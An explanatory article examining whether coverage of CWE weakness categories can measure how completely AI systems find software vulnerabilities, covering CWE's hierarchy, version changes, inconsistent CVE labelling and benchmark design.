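# Weakness categories such as CWE as a measure of how completely AI can find software vulnerabilities

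## What is CWE, and what would it mean to use it as a coverage map?

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software and hardware insecure. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, maintains it with sponsorship from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Each kind of mistake has a number and a name. For example, CWE-798, Use of Hard-coded Credentials, covers passwords and keys that a developer has written directly into a product's source code.

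Programmers, teachers and makers of security tools use the catalogue as a shared vocabulary. Researchers have recently also begun using it to gauge how broadly AI systems can find security flaws. A benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) that spans many CWE entries appears to test this ability broadly, and a system that succeeds across all of them may seem to have a complete ability to find flaws. Whether it does depends on what the entries are and what "complete" means.

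### Weaknesses and vulnerabilities

Suppose a program answers messages from strangers by sending each message back. The sender gives the message's length at the start, and the program copies that many characters without checking how many arrived. If a stranger sends five letters but gives the length as 300, the reply contains those five letters and the next 295 characters in the computer's memory, which might include a password.

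The mistake here, using a stated length without checking it, is a weakness. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines a weakness as a condition that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is one or more weaknesses in a particular product that an attacker can exploit to do harm. The same weakness may exist in many other programs and be harmless in most of them, perhaps because no stranger can reach them. CWE lists kinds of weakness, while a related list that MITRE launched in 1999, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), records individual vulnerabilities.

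The example closely resembles a real flaw that researchers found in 2014 in OpenSSL, a library that much of the web used to encrypt its traffic. The flaw became famous as Heartbleed. It has one entry in CVE, CVE-2014-0160, but more than one CWE number can describe it. MITRE's *CWE-130*, the catalogue page for length fields that do not match the data, describes Heartbleed as a chain in which the inconsistent length (CWE-130) allows a read past the end of the data (CWE-126). NIST's *CVE-2014-0160 Detail*, the record in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, classifies the flaw as CWE-125, out-of-bounds read. All three numbers are defensible, because CWE-130 names the original mistake, while CWE-126 and CWE-125 name its result at different levels of detail.

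One weakness can also underlie many vulnerabilities. MITRE's page on CWE-130 lists about two dozen real examples, in software including web servers, a chat program, a PDF viewer and a traffic analyser. So there is no fixed ratio between the number of weaknesses covered and the number of vulnerabilities found.

### Why the list exists

CWE began as a way to help buyers compare tools that scan code for security flaws. In 2005 these tools were new, and the industry had no common vocabulary for what they could find. Martin, Christey and Jarzombek, in *The Case for Common Flaw Enumeration*, proposed a standard list of flaw types that would serve as a "measuring stick". Vendors would state which types their products look for, buyers would compare the statements, and tests would check them. MITRE had already sorted more than 1,400 real vulnerabilities from CVE into 290 types as a first draft. MITRE's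 *History* dates the first release of the list under the name CWE to 2006.

Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, has 1,477 entries, of which 956 are weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). The other 521 include groupings of weaknesses that share some feature, and views that arrange entries for a purpose such as hardware design. Only the 956 weaknesses describe mistakes that someone could look for in a product, and they range from very general to very specific.

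People now use the list for much more than its original purpose of choosing security tools. Analysts attach CWE numbers to CVE records so that a software maker can see which mistakes it keeps repeating. MITRE uses the same records to rank the 25 most dangerous weaknesses each year. Developers consult the entries, many of which include sample code and suggested remedies, to avoid making the mistakes themselves, and MITRE gives this kind of prevention as CWE's main goal. *New to CWE*, MITRE's introduction for beginners, still mentions organisations that use the list to evaluate security tools.

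### From tool claims to a map of ability

The idea of a coverage map is nearly as old as CWE. MITRE created a standard format for one, the Coverage Claims Representation, in which vendors tell customers exactly which CWE weaknesses they claim they can find. MITRE's *Documents* dates the format's description to 2011. MITRE's *Process Approach* describes the benefit to buyers as "some level of assurance" about what a given tool would find.

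Such a claim has a fairly clear meaning for a conventional scanner, because its makers write rules for particular kinds of flaw and know which rules exist. Martin and colleagues treated how well the rules work as a separate question. They looked to a government project to build test data for measuring precision (the share of a tool's reports that are correct) and recall (the share of the flaws present that it reports).

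A language model has no such set of rules, so nobody can look up its coverage in a specification. To map its coverage, a researcher has to give the model tasks that contain each weakness on the list and fill in a cell wherever it succeeds. People naturally read the filled cells as the extent of the model's ability and the blank ones as its limits. On that reading, a filled cell means both that the model looks for this kind of flaw and that it finds it reliably, two claims that Martin and colleagues had kept separate.

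Recent benchmarks provide plenty of data for such maps. *CWE-bench* (2026) has 250 tasks spanning 185 CWE types, eight programming languages and at least part of every category in the OWASP Top 10, a well-known list of broad web application risks. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tests AI agents on 132 business-logic vulnerabilities, which are flaws in what an application allows people to do, and reports 36 CWE labels among them. These figures describe the tests and support a claim about AI's ability only when combined with results, and it matters a great deal which claim is made.

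### Three claims under one name

"Full human-level coverage" can mean at least three things. For a given category, let V be the set of its vulnerabilities in some body of software, A the ones the AI system finds, and E the ones a human expert finds.

- The *breadth claim* is that the system succeeds at least once in every category: A is never empty.
- The *rate claim* is that the system succeeds at least as often as an expert in every category: |A|/|V| is never smaller than |E|/|V|.
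- The *recall claim* is that in every category the system finds everything that the best specialist in that category would find. If E now stands for the specialist's findings, all of E lies inside A.

The recall claim is the strongest. A system that finds everything the specialist finds must have a success rate at least as high as the specialist's. If experts find something in every category, a system that matches their rate must also have at least one success in each. The weaker claims don't imply the stronger ones, as an invented example shows. A collection of programs contains thirty vulnerabilities, ten in each of three categories. A different human specialist searches for each category, and one AI system searches for all of them.

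| Category | Present | Specialist finds | AI finds | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked lengths | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Hard-coded passwords | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Missing permission checks | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The breadth claim holds because the system has found something in every category, leaving no blank cells on its map. The rate claim fails because the system finds only two of the ten missing permission checks, while the specialist finds six. The recall claim fails for permission checks too, and also for hard-coded passwords, even though the system and the specialist each find eight of those. Only six of the eight are the same, so the system misses two flaws that the specialist finds.

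A pooled score would hide this. The system finds twenty of the thirty vulnerabilities and the specialists together find nineteen, so the system scores higher. But its whole advantage comes from finding unchecked lengths, which doesn't help a company whose software lacks permission checks.

The same gap could exist in published results. In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found 35 of the 132 vulnerabilities (26.5%) in the "greybox" setting, where a tester has some inside knowledge of the application. Because one vulnerability can have several CWE labels, those 35 could in principle fill all 36 cells of the map while the other 97 remained undiscovered.

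The recall claim is also odd in one respect. No human being is the best specialist in 956 kinds of weakness, so the claim compares one system with an entire profession, each member working on his or her best subject. Someone who calls a system "human-level" may not intend anything so demanding. It is, however, what "complete" suggests, and it is roughly what a company would want to know before it stopped paying for human review. (Precision is a separate question. A system that flagged every line of code as a flaw would satisfy all three claims and be useless.)

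### What the inference has to assume

A filled map shows the extent of a system's ability only if the list is complete, its categories are comparable, and success on a sample of tasks in a category represents success across the whole category.

MITRE aims for completeness but has never claimed to have reached it. Martin and colleagues described their 290 types as "not exhaustive", and MITRE has been adding to the list in response to events ever since. Hardware is the clearest example. MITRE says it added support for hardware weaknesses only in 2020, in response to problems such as Rowhammer, Meltdown and Spectre, attacks on memory chips and processors that researchers had already published. An AI system that found weaknesses in every CWE category in 2019 would not have shown whether it could find flaws like these.

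Smaller gaps keep turning up. Version 5.0 includes a new entry, CWE-1461, for security-relevant differences between how a hardware design behaves in simulation and how it behaves once engineers have turned it into circuitry. A working group from chip companies, universities and government wrote it to fill what MITRE calls an "identified coverage gap". MITRE updates CWE three to four times a year, according to its *About CWE*. These additions improve the catalogue, but they also make it harder to use as a measure of completeness. People who discover a new kind of flaw are finding something CWE has no category for yet, and they probably include some of the specialists with whom the recall claim compares the system.

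The assumption that CWE's categories are comparable looks even less secure. The 2005 draft had 47 types in its group for tricks with file and directory names, some differing by little more than a dot or a space, while "Business Rule Violations or Logic Errors" was a single type in a miscellaneous group. A map with one cell per type would have given file names 47 times the weight of business logic. MITRE has reorganised the list many times, but business logic still doesn't fit into it well. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* discourages the term, and explains that recognising such flaws takes knowledge of the particular business, since the code may run without any clear error.

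CWE categories also overlap. MITRE notes that CWE-130 "probably overlaps other categories", and a system that found Heartbleed could be credited under any of three entries. Some flaws arise only when several weaknesses occur together. The glossary's example is an attack that redirects a program to the wrong file, which requires predictable names, loose permissions and bad timing at once. A system could pass a separate test on each of these and still miss the combination. MITRE acknowledges that weaknesses "defy strict categorization along only one characteristic", so the percentage of categories a system covers doesn't measure the percentage of vulnerabilities it can find.

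The remaining assumption is that solving a few tasks in a category shows an ability to find other weaknesses in that category. The examples of CWE-130 include a comment inside a picture sent to a chat program, the length of an encryption key in a PDF file, and a web request whose stated length exceeds the data it contains. All three involve the same weakness, but a searcher who spotted one could easily miss the next, because each requires knowledge of a different format and program.

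Benchmarks that cover many types have little room for this kind of variety. If each task in *CWE-bench* tests one type, at least 120 of its 185 types have only a single task. The public part of the benchmark covers 91 types and the held-out part covers 126, so only 32 types appear in both. For most types, then, nobody can check a result from the public tasks against the held-out ones. *CWE-bench* also groups the types into ten broader classes of 17 to 40 tasks each. This makes the scores more reliable, but a class score doesn't show which types within the class a system can handle.

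A test set can have the right mix of categories but too few cases to support a conclusion about any one of them. *ChainVul* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models and agents detect vulnerabilities, used samples of 100 or 300 cases for most of its experiments. The mix of CWE types in these samples closely follows that of the full benchmark (correlations of 0.909 and 0.986). For results on individual CWE types, it used the full benchmark so that each type would have enough cases to compare, and tested only one model, GPT-5.5.

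## How finely does CWE divide weaknesses?

Many of CWE's 956 weaknesses are broader or narrower descriptions of one another, so CWE lists fewer than 956 separate kinds of mistake. MITRE arranges the weaknesses in a hierarchy with four levels of abstraction. Pillars, the top level, are broad themes such as improper access control. Risk Based Prioritization, an independent online guide, counts ten pillars. Classes, the next level, are still very general and usually apply to any programming language or technology. Bases are detailed enough for someone to say how to detect or prevent the mistake. Variants are the most specific and usually concern one language or type of product.

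MITRE's *CWE VIEW* page for the full hierarchy also separates the lower three levels by how many "dimensions" an entry specifies. The dimensions are behaviour (what the product does), resource (what it acts on), property, technology and language. A class typically specifies one or two of these, a base two or three, and a variant three to five. The ranges overlap, so MITRE has to decide whether an entry that specifies two dimensions is a class or a base.

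### One flaw, six entries

A buffer is memory that a program sets aside for data. The stack is the area of memory where a program keeps the working data of whichever function is running. If a program writes more data to a buffer on the stack than the buffer can hold, the excess overwrites whatever comes next in memory. This is a stack-based buffer overflow (CWE-121), and each level above it in the CWE hierarchy describes it more generally.

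| Entry | Level | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-121 | Variant | Writing past the end of a buffer on the stack |
| CWE-787 | Base | Writing outside any buffer, past its end or before its beginning |
| CWE-119 | Class | Reading or writing outside any buffer |
| CWE-118 | Class | Going outside the limits of anything a program reaches by index or pointer, such as memory or a file |
| CWE-664 | Pillar | Failing to control a resource properly at some point in its lifetime |

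The upper three links hold in version 5.0. GCVE's *CWE-787*, a public vulnerability database's copy of the current entry, lists CWE-787 as a child of CWE-119. MITRE's *CWE-118* lists CWE-119 as its child and CWE-664 as its parent. The lowest link, between CWE-787 and CWE-121, comes from MITRE's *CWE-787* in version 4.20, published in April 2026, and MITRE edited that entry's relationships again for version 5.0. The 5.0 hierarchy shows CWE-121 under another base, CWE-788, which covers reading or writing past the end of a buffer. CWE-121 may still be a child of CWE-787 as well, because a weakness can have several parents.

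The two parents exist because MITRE divides CWE-119 in two ways: by whether the program reads (CWE-125) or writes (CWE-787), and by whether it goes before the start of a buffer (CWE-786) or past its end (CWE-788). A write past the end fits both CWE-787 and CWE-788. Six entries therefore correctly describe a stack-based buffer overflow, the five in the table and CWE-788. The makers of a benchmark containing only this flaw could report that it covers one CWE entry or six, depending on whether they count the more general ones.

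The more general an entry is, the less one success shows about an AI's ability to find the other weaknesses in it. In version 5.0, the pillar CWE-664 includes stack overflows, but also passwords that never expire, firmware that nobody can update, and covert channels, which are hidden ways of passing information between programs. Finding a stack overflow is no evidence that an AI can find any of the others.

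Counting only one level, such as bases, would still count some weaknesses along with their own subdivisions, because a parent and its child can be at the same level. CWE-118 and CWE-119 are both classes, although CWE-118 contains CWE-119. CWE-787 is a base, and so were three of its five children in version 4.20.

Ordinary names for flaws are no better as units. MITRE's *CWE-119* advises avoiding "buffer overflow" where possible when labelling vulnerabilities, because some people use the term for writing past the end of a buffer and others for any read or write outside it.

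### Views and groupings

Version 5.0 also has 396 groupings and 58 views. MITRE has presumably withdrawn the remaining 67 of its 1,477 entries. CWE-1218, Memory Buffer Errors, is a grouping that contains CWE-787. Unlike a grouping, a pillar describes a mistake, though in very general terms.

CWE has different views because people want different things from the catalogue. When MITRE released version 1.0, Christey (2008) compared its two main views. The development view was for programmers and toolmakers, and it borrowed from earlier classifications so that many of them would find it familiar. The research view used a single fixed perspective and dealt only with weaknesses. According to MITRE's notes, as reproduced by the vulnerability search site CVE Find, the development view is meant to keep to one level of abstraction and leaves some entries out. The same weakness can also appear in several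 of its groupings.

The research view is CWE's most complete view. MITRE renamed it the Complete Weakness Hierarchy in version 5.0, and it holds 954 of the 956 weaknesses. Risk Based Prioritization puts its maximum depth at six levels. Some entries fall under more than one branch, so adding up the branches would count them more than once. For example, CWE-588, a mistake in how a program interprets a pointer, comes under both the pillar for controlling resources and the one for following coding standards.

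Organisations that label published vulnerabilities, such as NIST's National Vulnerability Database, use a much smaller, simplified view. MITRE's *CWE VIEW* page describes it as incomplete "by design". It has only two levels and is limited to the most common weaknesses to make it easy to use. In version 4.17, from April 2025, it contained 130 of CWE's 943 weaknesses, or about one in seven.

These two views can give different counts for the same set of flaws. In version 4.18, CWE-119 had ten children in the research view and four in the simplified one. The four don't include CWE-121 or its counterpart CWE-122, which covers overflows on the heap, the memory a program requests as it runs. They do include both CWE-787 and CWE-120, copying data without checking its size, but the research view places CWE-120 a level lower, under CWE-787.

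Three records in GCVE's list of vulnerabilities labelled CWE-787 show how the choice of view affects a count. A stack overflow in a Tenda router is also labelled CWE-121, and a heap overflow in Chrome's PDF software is also labelled CWE-122. A stack overflow in a program called pdf2xml has only the CWE-787 label. Someone would count three CWE entries across these records with the full catalogue, but one with the simplified view.

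MITRE faced this choice in ranking the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. It used to convert the labels on CVE records to a smaller subset of CWE before ranking them, but for the 2025 list it counted labels from the whole catalogue. This kind of change can alter the ranking even if the vulnerabilities are the same.

### Where the catalogue is fine and where it is coarse

Neither view divides the subject evenly, and memory errors are among the most finely divided areas. CWE-119 has ten children, and at least nine more entries lie beneath them, including separate ones for freeing the same memory twice and for using memory after freeing it. One likely reason is that people have studied these errors for so long. In its text for CWE-787, MITRE describes techniques for detecting buffer errors as "more mature than for most other weakness types".

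CWE also divides computer chip weaknesses finely. The pillar for access control includes more than twenty entries about hardware. One of them, CWE-1294, concerns the identifiers that parts of a chip use to show what they may do. Its five children cover identifiers that a design assigns without enough restriction, generates incorrectly, decodes incorrectly, converts incorrectly or leaves out. A benchmark with a task for CWE-1294 and each of its children would cover six entries but test only chip identifiers.

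Other entries are broad but have few or no subdivisions. CWE-118 applies to memory, files and anything else a program can index, but its only child is the entry for memory buffers. This branch has about twenty narrower entries for memory errors and none for errors in reading a file by position.

CWE divides permission-check flaws less finely than injection, the family of flaws in which outside input changes the meaning of a command or document. In the simplified view, injection (CWE-74) has nine children, including separate entries for database queries, operating-system commands, web pages and spreadsheet files. Missing Authorization (CWE-862), which covers any failure to check whether someone is allowed to do something, and Incorrect Authorization (CWE-863), which covers checks that exist but are wrong, have one child each.

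Business logic flaws are harder to count because they have no branch of their own in CWE. Their heading, CWE-840, is a grouping, so it isn't one of the 956 weaknesses. Individual flaws can still receive CWE numbers, as those in *Discovery or Memorization?* did, but those numbers refer to problems that also occur in other software, such as a missing check. None corresponds to a type of business rule, such as a limit on refunds, the way CWE-121 corresponds to a type of memory.

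CWE's divisions are uneven partly because people write entries for mistakes that somebody has noticed and thought worth distinguishing, so well-studied subjects get more entries. MITRE recognises this and suggests that academic researchers look for future work in general classes with few children. A branch may have few entries because few kinds of mistake are possible there or because nobody has looked closely, and we can't tell which from the number of entries.

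If a score gives every entry equal weight, families of related weaknesses that CWE divides more finely count for more, even though nobody chose those weights to reflect danger or difficulty. A family with n of a list's N entries determines n/N of the score. In the simplified view, injection and its children make up 10 of the 130 entries, while the two authorization classes and their children make up 4. A system that failed at everything in the injection family would lose 7.7 percentage points, and one that failed at everything in the authorization family would lose 3.1.

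The weights can also change when MITRE divides an entry. Suppose a system succeeds in every entry of the simplified view except the four for authorization. It scores 126 out of 130, or 97%. If MITRE then divided Missing Authorization into ten narrower entries and kept the original, the system would fail the new entries too and score 126 out of 140, or 90%, though its ability had not changed.

Equal weights also ignore how often each weakness occurs. GCVE links 16,871 vulnerability records to CWE-787. On a map of the whole catalogue, that entry counts as much as CWE-14, a variant about compilers that remove code meant to erase sensitive data from memory. Weighting by number of records would give a different answer, but not necessarily a better one, because rare weaknesses can still be serious. Anyone who reports the share of categories covered has chosen equal weights, perhaps without noticing.

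Some entries aren't suitable for a test of finding vulnerabilities. MITRE has a view for quality issues that "only indirectly" make vulnerabilities easier to introduce or harder to detect and fix. CWE-1103, for example, covers the use of outside components that don't work equally well on every platform, a maintenance problem that may never give an attacker anything to exploit. A benchmark of exploitable flaws could reasonably omit such entries, but omitting them would still lower its coverage of the 956.

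### What changed in version 5.0

Version 5.0 added 16 weaknesses and deprecated three, meaning that MITRE withdrew them from normal use. The total rose from 944 to 956, though, which fits 15 additions better than 16. The change is small, but some of the new entries alter how the old ones are organized.

Judging by their numbers, the additions include CWE-1472, for passwords, keys and other credentials that remain valid for too long, and CWE-1474, a class for data that changes its meaning when a program converts it. MITRE placed CWE-1472 above two older entries, one for products with no password expiry and one for products whose passwords expire too late. It placed CWE-1474 above the older entry for incorrect type conversion. Both new entries generalise mistakes that CWE already covered in part. For a benchmark that had tasks for both password entries, there is now a third, broader entry to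 consider, although attackers may not have done anything new.

Earlier revisions changed far more. Between version 3.0 in 2017 and version 4.0 in 2020, MITRE removed 912 of the catalogue's 3,490 parent-child links, about a quarter, and added 1,008. MITRE also makes smaller corrections between major versions. MITRE (2019) added a missing parent in the simplified view, and a January 2026 update corrected the view for the latest Top 25. Any score that combines specific entries under their parents therefore depends on the CWE version as well as the view.

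The new name "Grouping" replaces "Category", which many people confused with "class". The confusion could affect counts considerably, because a claim to cover some number of "CWE categories" might refer to the 956 weaknesses or to the 396 groupings formerly called categories.

Version 5.0 also records dimensions as separate pieces of data. For CWE-118, they include the behaviour "access" and the resource property "indexable". For CWE-787, the behaviour is "write", the resource is "memory buffer" and the property is "out-of-bounds". These dimensions show that CWE-787, the lower entry, is narrower in both the action and the resource it affects. MITRE can also attach dimensions to the links between entries to state how a parent and child differ. This could help benchmark makers explain whether their tasks require a searcher to recognise different mistakes or the same mistake in different places.

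Another addition is an "Overlaps" relationship, for entries that cover some of the same weaknesses without either containing the other. It works in both directions, and MITRE describes such cases as uncommon. CWE previously had no formal way to record them, so software that processed the catalogue could easily treat overlapping entries as separate. Some software may still do so, because MITRE released version 4.21 alongside 5.0 for organisations that need the older data format, which includes some of the new information only as notes or in reduced form.

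### A classification or a vocabulary?

The most basic criticism of CWE as a classification is that its entries aren't mutually exclusive. MITRE's notes on the full hierarchy suggest this is hard to avoid, because some vulnerabilities, like Heartbleed, involve more than one weakness.

Another criticism is that two careful people can classify the same flaw differently. Christey conceded this in the 2008 comparison, in a passage that Risk Based Prioritization reproduces. Even where the hierarchy helps, "ambiguous classification can still happen" because people look at a flaw from different perspectives or part of the hierarchy is incomplete. The development view also has many groupings, so two people can follow different paths to different entries.

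NIST developed an alternative, the Bugs Framework, in response to similar complaints that CWE's descriptions are often imprecise and leave cause and effect unclear, and that its entries have gaps and overlaps. The framework describes each weakness using standard terms for its cause, the operation that goes wrong and the consequence, rather than listing weaknesses one by one. It treats a vulnerability as a chain in which the consequence of one weakness becomes the cause of the next. Heartbleed, for example, would be described roughly as a missing length check, which leads to the use of a wrong size, which leads to a read past the end of a buffer. CWE can express much the same sequence by linking entries, but a CVE record that gives only one CWE number leaves out that sequence.

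A scheme like this would make it easier to see what a benchmark varies between tasks. It wouldn't determine how much each variation should count, because some combinations of cause, operation and consequence are common and others very rare. It is only partly a rival to CWE. Irena Bojanova, who leads the Bugs Framework, belonged to the working group behind CWE-1461, and the dimensions in version 5.0 move CWE partway towards descriptions made from parts.

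MITRE built CWE to give people a shared vocabulary for weaknesses. In September 2026, on the programme's twentieth anniversary, it described CWE's purpose as helping the security community "understand and communicate about" recurring weaknesses. A shared vocabulary can have general and specific terms for the same thing, and it needs more terms where specialists make finer distinctions. The overlap with CWE-787 and CWE-788 does not hinder a programmer who looks up CWE-121 to learn how to prevent stack overflows. This structure suits the uses MITRE has in mind, but it gives no reason to expect any two entries to be equally broad.

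## How consistently are vulnerabilities assigned to CWE categories?

A score for each CWE category is meaningful only if the vulnerabilities are in the right categories. The organisation that issues the CVE record for a published vulnerability has the first chance to assign a category. Hundreds of organisations can issue records, including software makers, security companies and MITRE. CISA sometimes adds a CWE label afterwards, and analysts at NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) may add another, so one record can have labels from several sources. People who build datasets and benchmarks then copy these labels or assign their own.

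Issuing bodies now do more of the labelling. They labelled 53% of the records that MITRE used for its 2024 ranking of dangerous weaknesses and 67% of those for 2025, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). The NVD used to try to analyse every record, but NIST (2026) ended that practice after submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Since 15 April 2026, its analysts have prioritised vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited and those in software that the US government uses or considers critical. MITRE thinks issuing bodies are best placed to choose labels because they know the products, but hundreds of organisations will probably label less consistently than one team would.

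### Root causes, consequences and chains

MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* tells labellers to identify the mistake that caused a vulnerability. This can be difficult because CVE descriptions often focus on what an attacker could achieve, such as gaining extra privileges, and many different mistakes can lead to the same result.

*How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of CVE-2026-26014. The software encrypted data using random numbers that must never repeat under the same key. If one did repeat, an attacker could recover an authentication key and forge messages. The root cause is the reuse of these numbers (CWE-323), but the NVD labelled the flaw by its consequence, exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200). A benchmark maker who searched the NVD for examples of CWE-323 would miss it.

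A vulnerability can have more than one correct label when it is a chain of weaknesses, as Heartbleed was. In CVE-2020-15158, a flaw in a communications library, a message whose stated length is too small makes a calculation go below zero (CWE-191), and the program then writes past the end of a heap buffer (CWE-122). The NVD listed both weaknesses and the more general CWE-119, but not their order. *Automated Mapping of CVE Vulnerability Records to MITRE CWE Weaknesses* (Haddad, Aaraj and colleagues, 2023) recorded the order and added a third step, code injection (CWE-94). That last step is questionable, because an attacker's ability to run code here is a consequence of the overflow, not another programming mistake.

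MITRE also tries to stop people from choosing labels that are too general. It gives each CWE entry a mapping note that marks its use as a label as allowed, allowed only after careful review, discouraged or prohibited. MITRE discourages CWE-20, Improper Input Validation, because people often use it when a more specific entry would fit. Nong and colleagues found that discouraged or prohibited entries still made up over 16% of the labels in their sample of NVD records.

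### Placeholder labels

Some records have no CWE category. The NVD labels them "NVD-CWE-noinfo" when there isn't enough information to choose one, and "NVD-CWE-Other" when the flaw doesn't fit any weakness in the simplified view of CWE that it uses. A flaw marked "Other" may still fit a weakness elsewhere in CWE.

Researchers usually drop these records. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026) excluded both placeholders, along with records that lacked a severity score or a usable description. Together, these exclusions removed 14.1% of valid records from 2022 and 5.6% of those from 2024. This is reasonable for training a classifier, but it makes the remaining vulnerabilities look easier to classify than vulnerabilities in general. Unusual flaws are probably dropped more often than others, and they matter a good deal in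 judging whether AI can find everything that experts find.

### How often labels disagree

*Unveiling Hidden Links Between Unseen Security Entities* (Alfasi, Shapira and Bremler Barr, 2024) compared the NVD with the database of Red Hat, a software company that also issues CVE records. Among vulnerabilities that both had labelled, 44.3% had different CWE numbers. Many others couldn't be compared, because 25.39% of all NVD records and 42.33% of Red Hat's had no CWE label.

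Two sources can assign different CWE categories to the same vulnerability and both be correct, so the 44.3% isn't an error rate. For CVE-2023-38545, for example, the NVD chose CWE-787 and Red Hat chose its more general parent, CWE-119. These choices would still put the flaw in different cells of a coverage map.

Haddad and colleagues had people review NVD labels while building a dataset of 4,012 records for machine learning. The reviewers kept about 77% of the labels. Some of their changes only added the order of the weaknesses in a chain, and others may have made the labels worse. For example, they replaced "missing release of resource" with "out-of-bounds write", which is a different problem, for a flaw that made a server run out of memory.

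People can agree much more closely when the task is narrow. For *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), two people independently checked small programs for each weakness on a short, fixed list. They disagreed in fewer than 5% of cases, and their kappa score, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.962 out of 1. Their task was much easier than that of an analyst who must choose among hundreds of labels based on a two-sentence description, because they had the code and only had to decide whether each listed weakness was present.

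The largest audit, by Nong and colleagues, distinguishes wrong labels from imprecise ones. It covers 15,556 vulnerabilities in open-source software, published between 2017 and 2026, for which the code fix was public. One AI tool used the description, the fix and other evidence to choose a CWE label for each vulnerability without seeing the NVD's label. When the two labels differed, a second AI model judged whether the NVD's was defensible. The table gives the results for the whole sample and for four of the weaknesses, grouped by NVD label.

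| NVD label | Records | Same as tool's | Different but defensible | Contradicted by evidence | NVD right, tool wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15,556 | 49.7% | 31.4% | 3.6% | 15.3% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 2,506 | 89.1% | 4.2% | 1.5% | 5.1% |
| Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | 344 | 47.1% | 41.0% | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| Heap-based buffer overflow (CWE-122) | 201 | 44.3% | 35.3% | 11.9% | 8.0% |
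| Missing authorization (CWE-862) | 232 | 47.0% | 15.5% | 2.2% | 35.3% |

The NVD's labels are often imprecise but seldom plainly wrong. Two of the researchers checked all 564 labels that the tool had flagged as contradicted and confirmed 434 errors, or 2.8% of the sample. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the second model caught only 84% of labels known to be wrong in a separate test, and nobody checked the cases where the tool and the NVD agreed. Vulnerabilities without a public fix could have a different error rate, since labellers have less evidence for them.

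The confirmed errors are too varied to correct easily. They involve 384 different pairs of wrong and right labels, and about four in five put the flaw in the wrong family of weaknesses. The most common error, at 23.1%, was naming a consequence instead of the root cause. Another 21.3% named the wrong weakness within the right family. For example, the NVD labelled CVE-2022-1160, a flaw in the text editor Vim, as a write outside a buffer when the program was reading outside it. The flaw's description had said only "heap buffer overflow".

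Labels also vary with the organisation that issued the record. The tool agreed with 83.5% of the labels on records from Wordfence, a WordPress security company, but only 39.2% on records from Red Hat. Nong and colleagues treat the issuing organisation as the best available sign of a label's quality. But some of the difference may come from the kinds of flaw each organisation handles, because cross-site scripting is common in WordPress plugins and easy to label.

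### How the 2025 Top 25 counted labels

MITRE's annual list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses depends heavily on how labels are treated. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) describes a dataset of 39,080 CVE records published between June 2024 and June 2025. An automated scan flagged 9,468 records whose labels looked too general or didn't match keywords in the description. MITRE asked the 281 organizations that had issued these records to review them, and received answers about 2,459. Its own team then examined some of the rest.

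Each weakness got a score of 100 × F × S. F is the number of records with that label, rescaled so that the rarest weakness has 0 and the most common has 1. S is the average severity of those records, similarly rescaled from 0 to 1. A weakness therefore has to be both common and severe to rank highly. Relabeling records changes F directly.

For earlier lists, MITRE "normalised" the labels by replacing any label outside the NVD's simplified view with its nearest ancestor in that view, or dropping it if it had none. For the 2025 list, MITRE counted labels as assigned, except those from one organisation that issues many vulnerability records. That organisation often gave both a specific weakness and its parent, so MITRE removed its parent labels to avoid counting both.

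The change in counting method had a large effect. CWE-269, Improper Privilege Management, had 219 records in 2025 and fell out of the Top 25. MITRE calculates that it would have had 633 under the old method, which would probably have kept it on the list. SecurityWeek (2025) reported that three kinds of buffer overflow joined the list while CWE-119, the general entry for memory buffer errors, left it. Much of the change between the 2024 and 2025 lists came from the counting rather than from programmers making different mistakes.

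The 2023 and 2024 lists aren't fully comparable either. For 2022 and 2023, MITRE's analysts identified chains of weaknesses and counted every weakness in them. They stopped in 2024, and MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2024) suggests this may be a major reason why integer overflow and two other weaknesses fell in the ranking. The number of records labelled CWE-787 also dropped by more than 2,000 that year, possibly because the NVD had fallen behind with its labelling. Comparing two years properly would require labelling and counting both sets of records the same way.

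### Language models as labellers

Automation could make it easier to assign CWE labels. In 2025, MITRE used a language model for the first time to suggest more specific labels. Reviewers didn't always accept its suggestions, but MITRE thought the model sometimes found details in linked documents that human analysts would have missed.

Published accuracy figures vary widely, partly because researchers test on different records. Nong and colleagues tested their tool on 100 vulnerabilities, and it chose the correct label for 85. With a single prompt and no tools, Claude Opus 4.6 labeled 74 correctly and GPT-5.4-mini, the smaller model the tool runs on, labeled 46 correctly. The tool took about a minute and cost seven cents per vulnerability, while three people with security knowledge took a median of 4.2 minutes. However, the researchers kept only vulnerabilities for which two of them agreed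 that the NVD's label was clearly right, so these were easier than average.

*Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification* (Mosievskiy, 2026) reports 87.4% accuracy for a much smaller model, also on a test set filtered for agreement. GPT-4 scored 72.0% on an older benchmark, CTI-Bench.

Dixit and colleagues tested a small language model, Phi-3.5-mini, on a less selective set of 36,325 vulnerabilities from 2024. After training on NVD labels from the two previous years, the model matched the NVD's label 70.9% of the time. Without that training, it matched 25.7% of the time in a sample of 2,000. A simple statistical method based on the words in each description reached 67.2%, so much of the task seems to be recognising standard phrases. The trained model did very badly on rare weaknesses, matching the NVD's label for only 7.0% of the 3,023 vulnerabilities whose labels were outside the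 100 most common in the training data.

A model trained on NVD labels can learn to repeat the NVD's mistakes, such as assigning CWE-200 where it doesn't belong, and be scored as correct when its answers are checked against the NVD. A community project called CWE CVE Benchmark is trying to build a set of "known-good" labels, but its published to-do list still includes defining "known-good".

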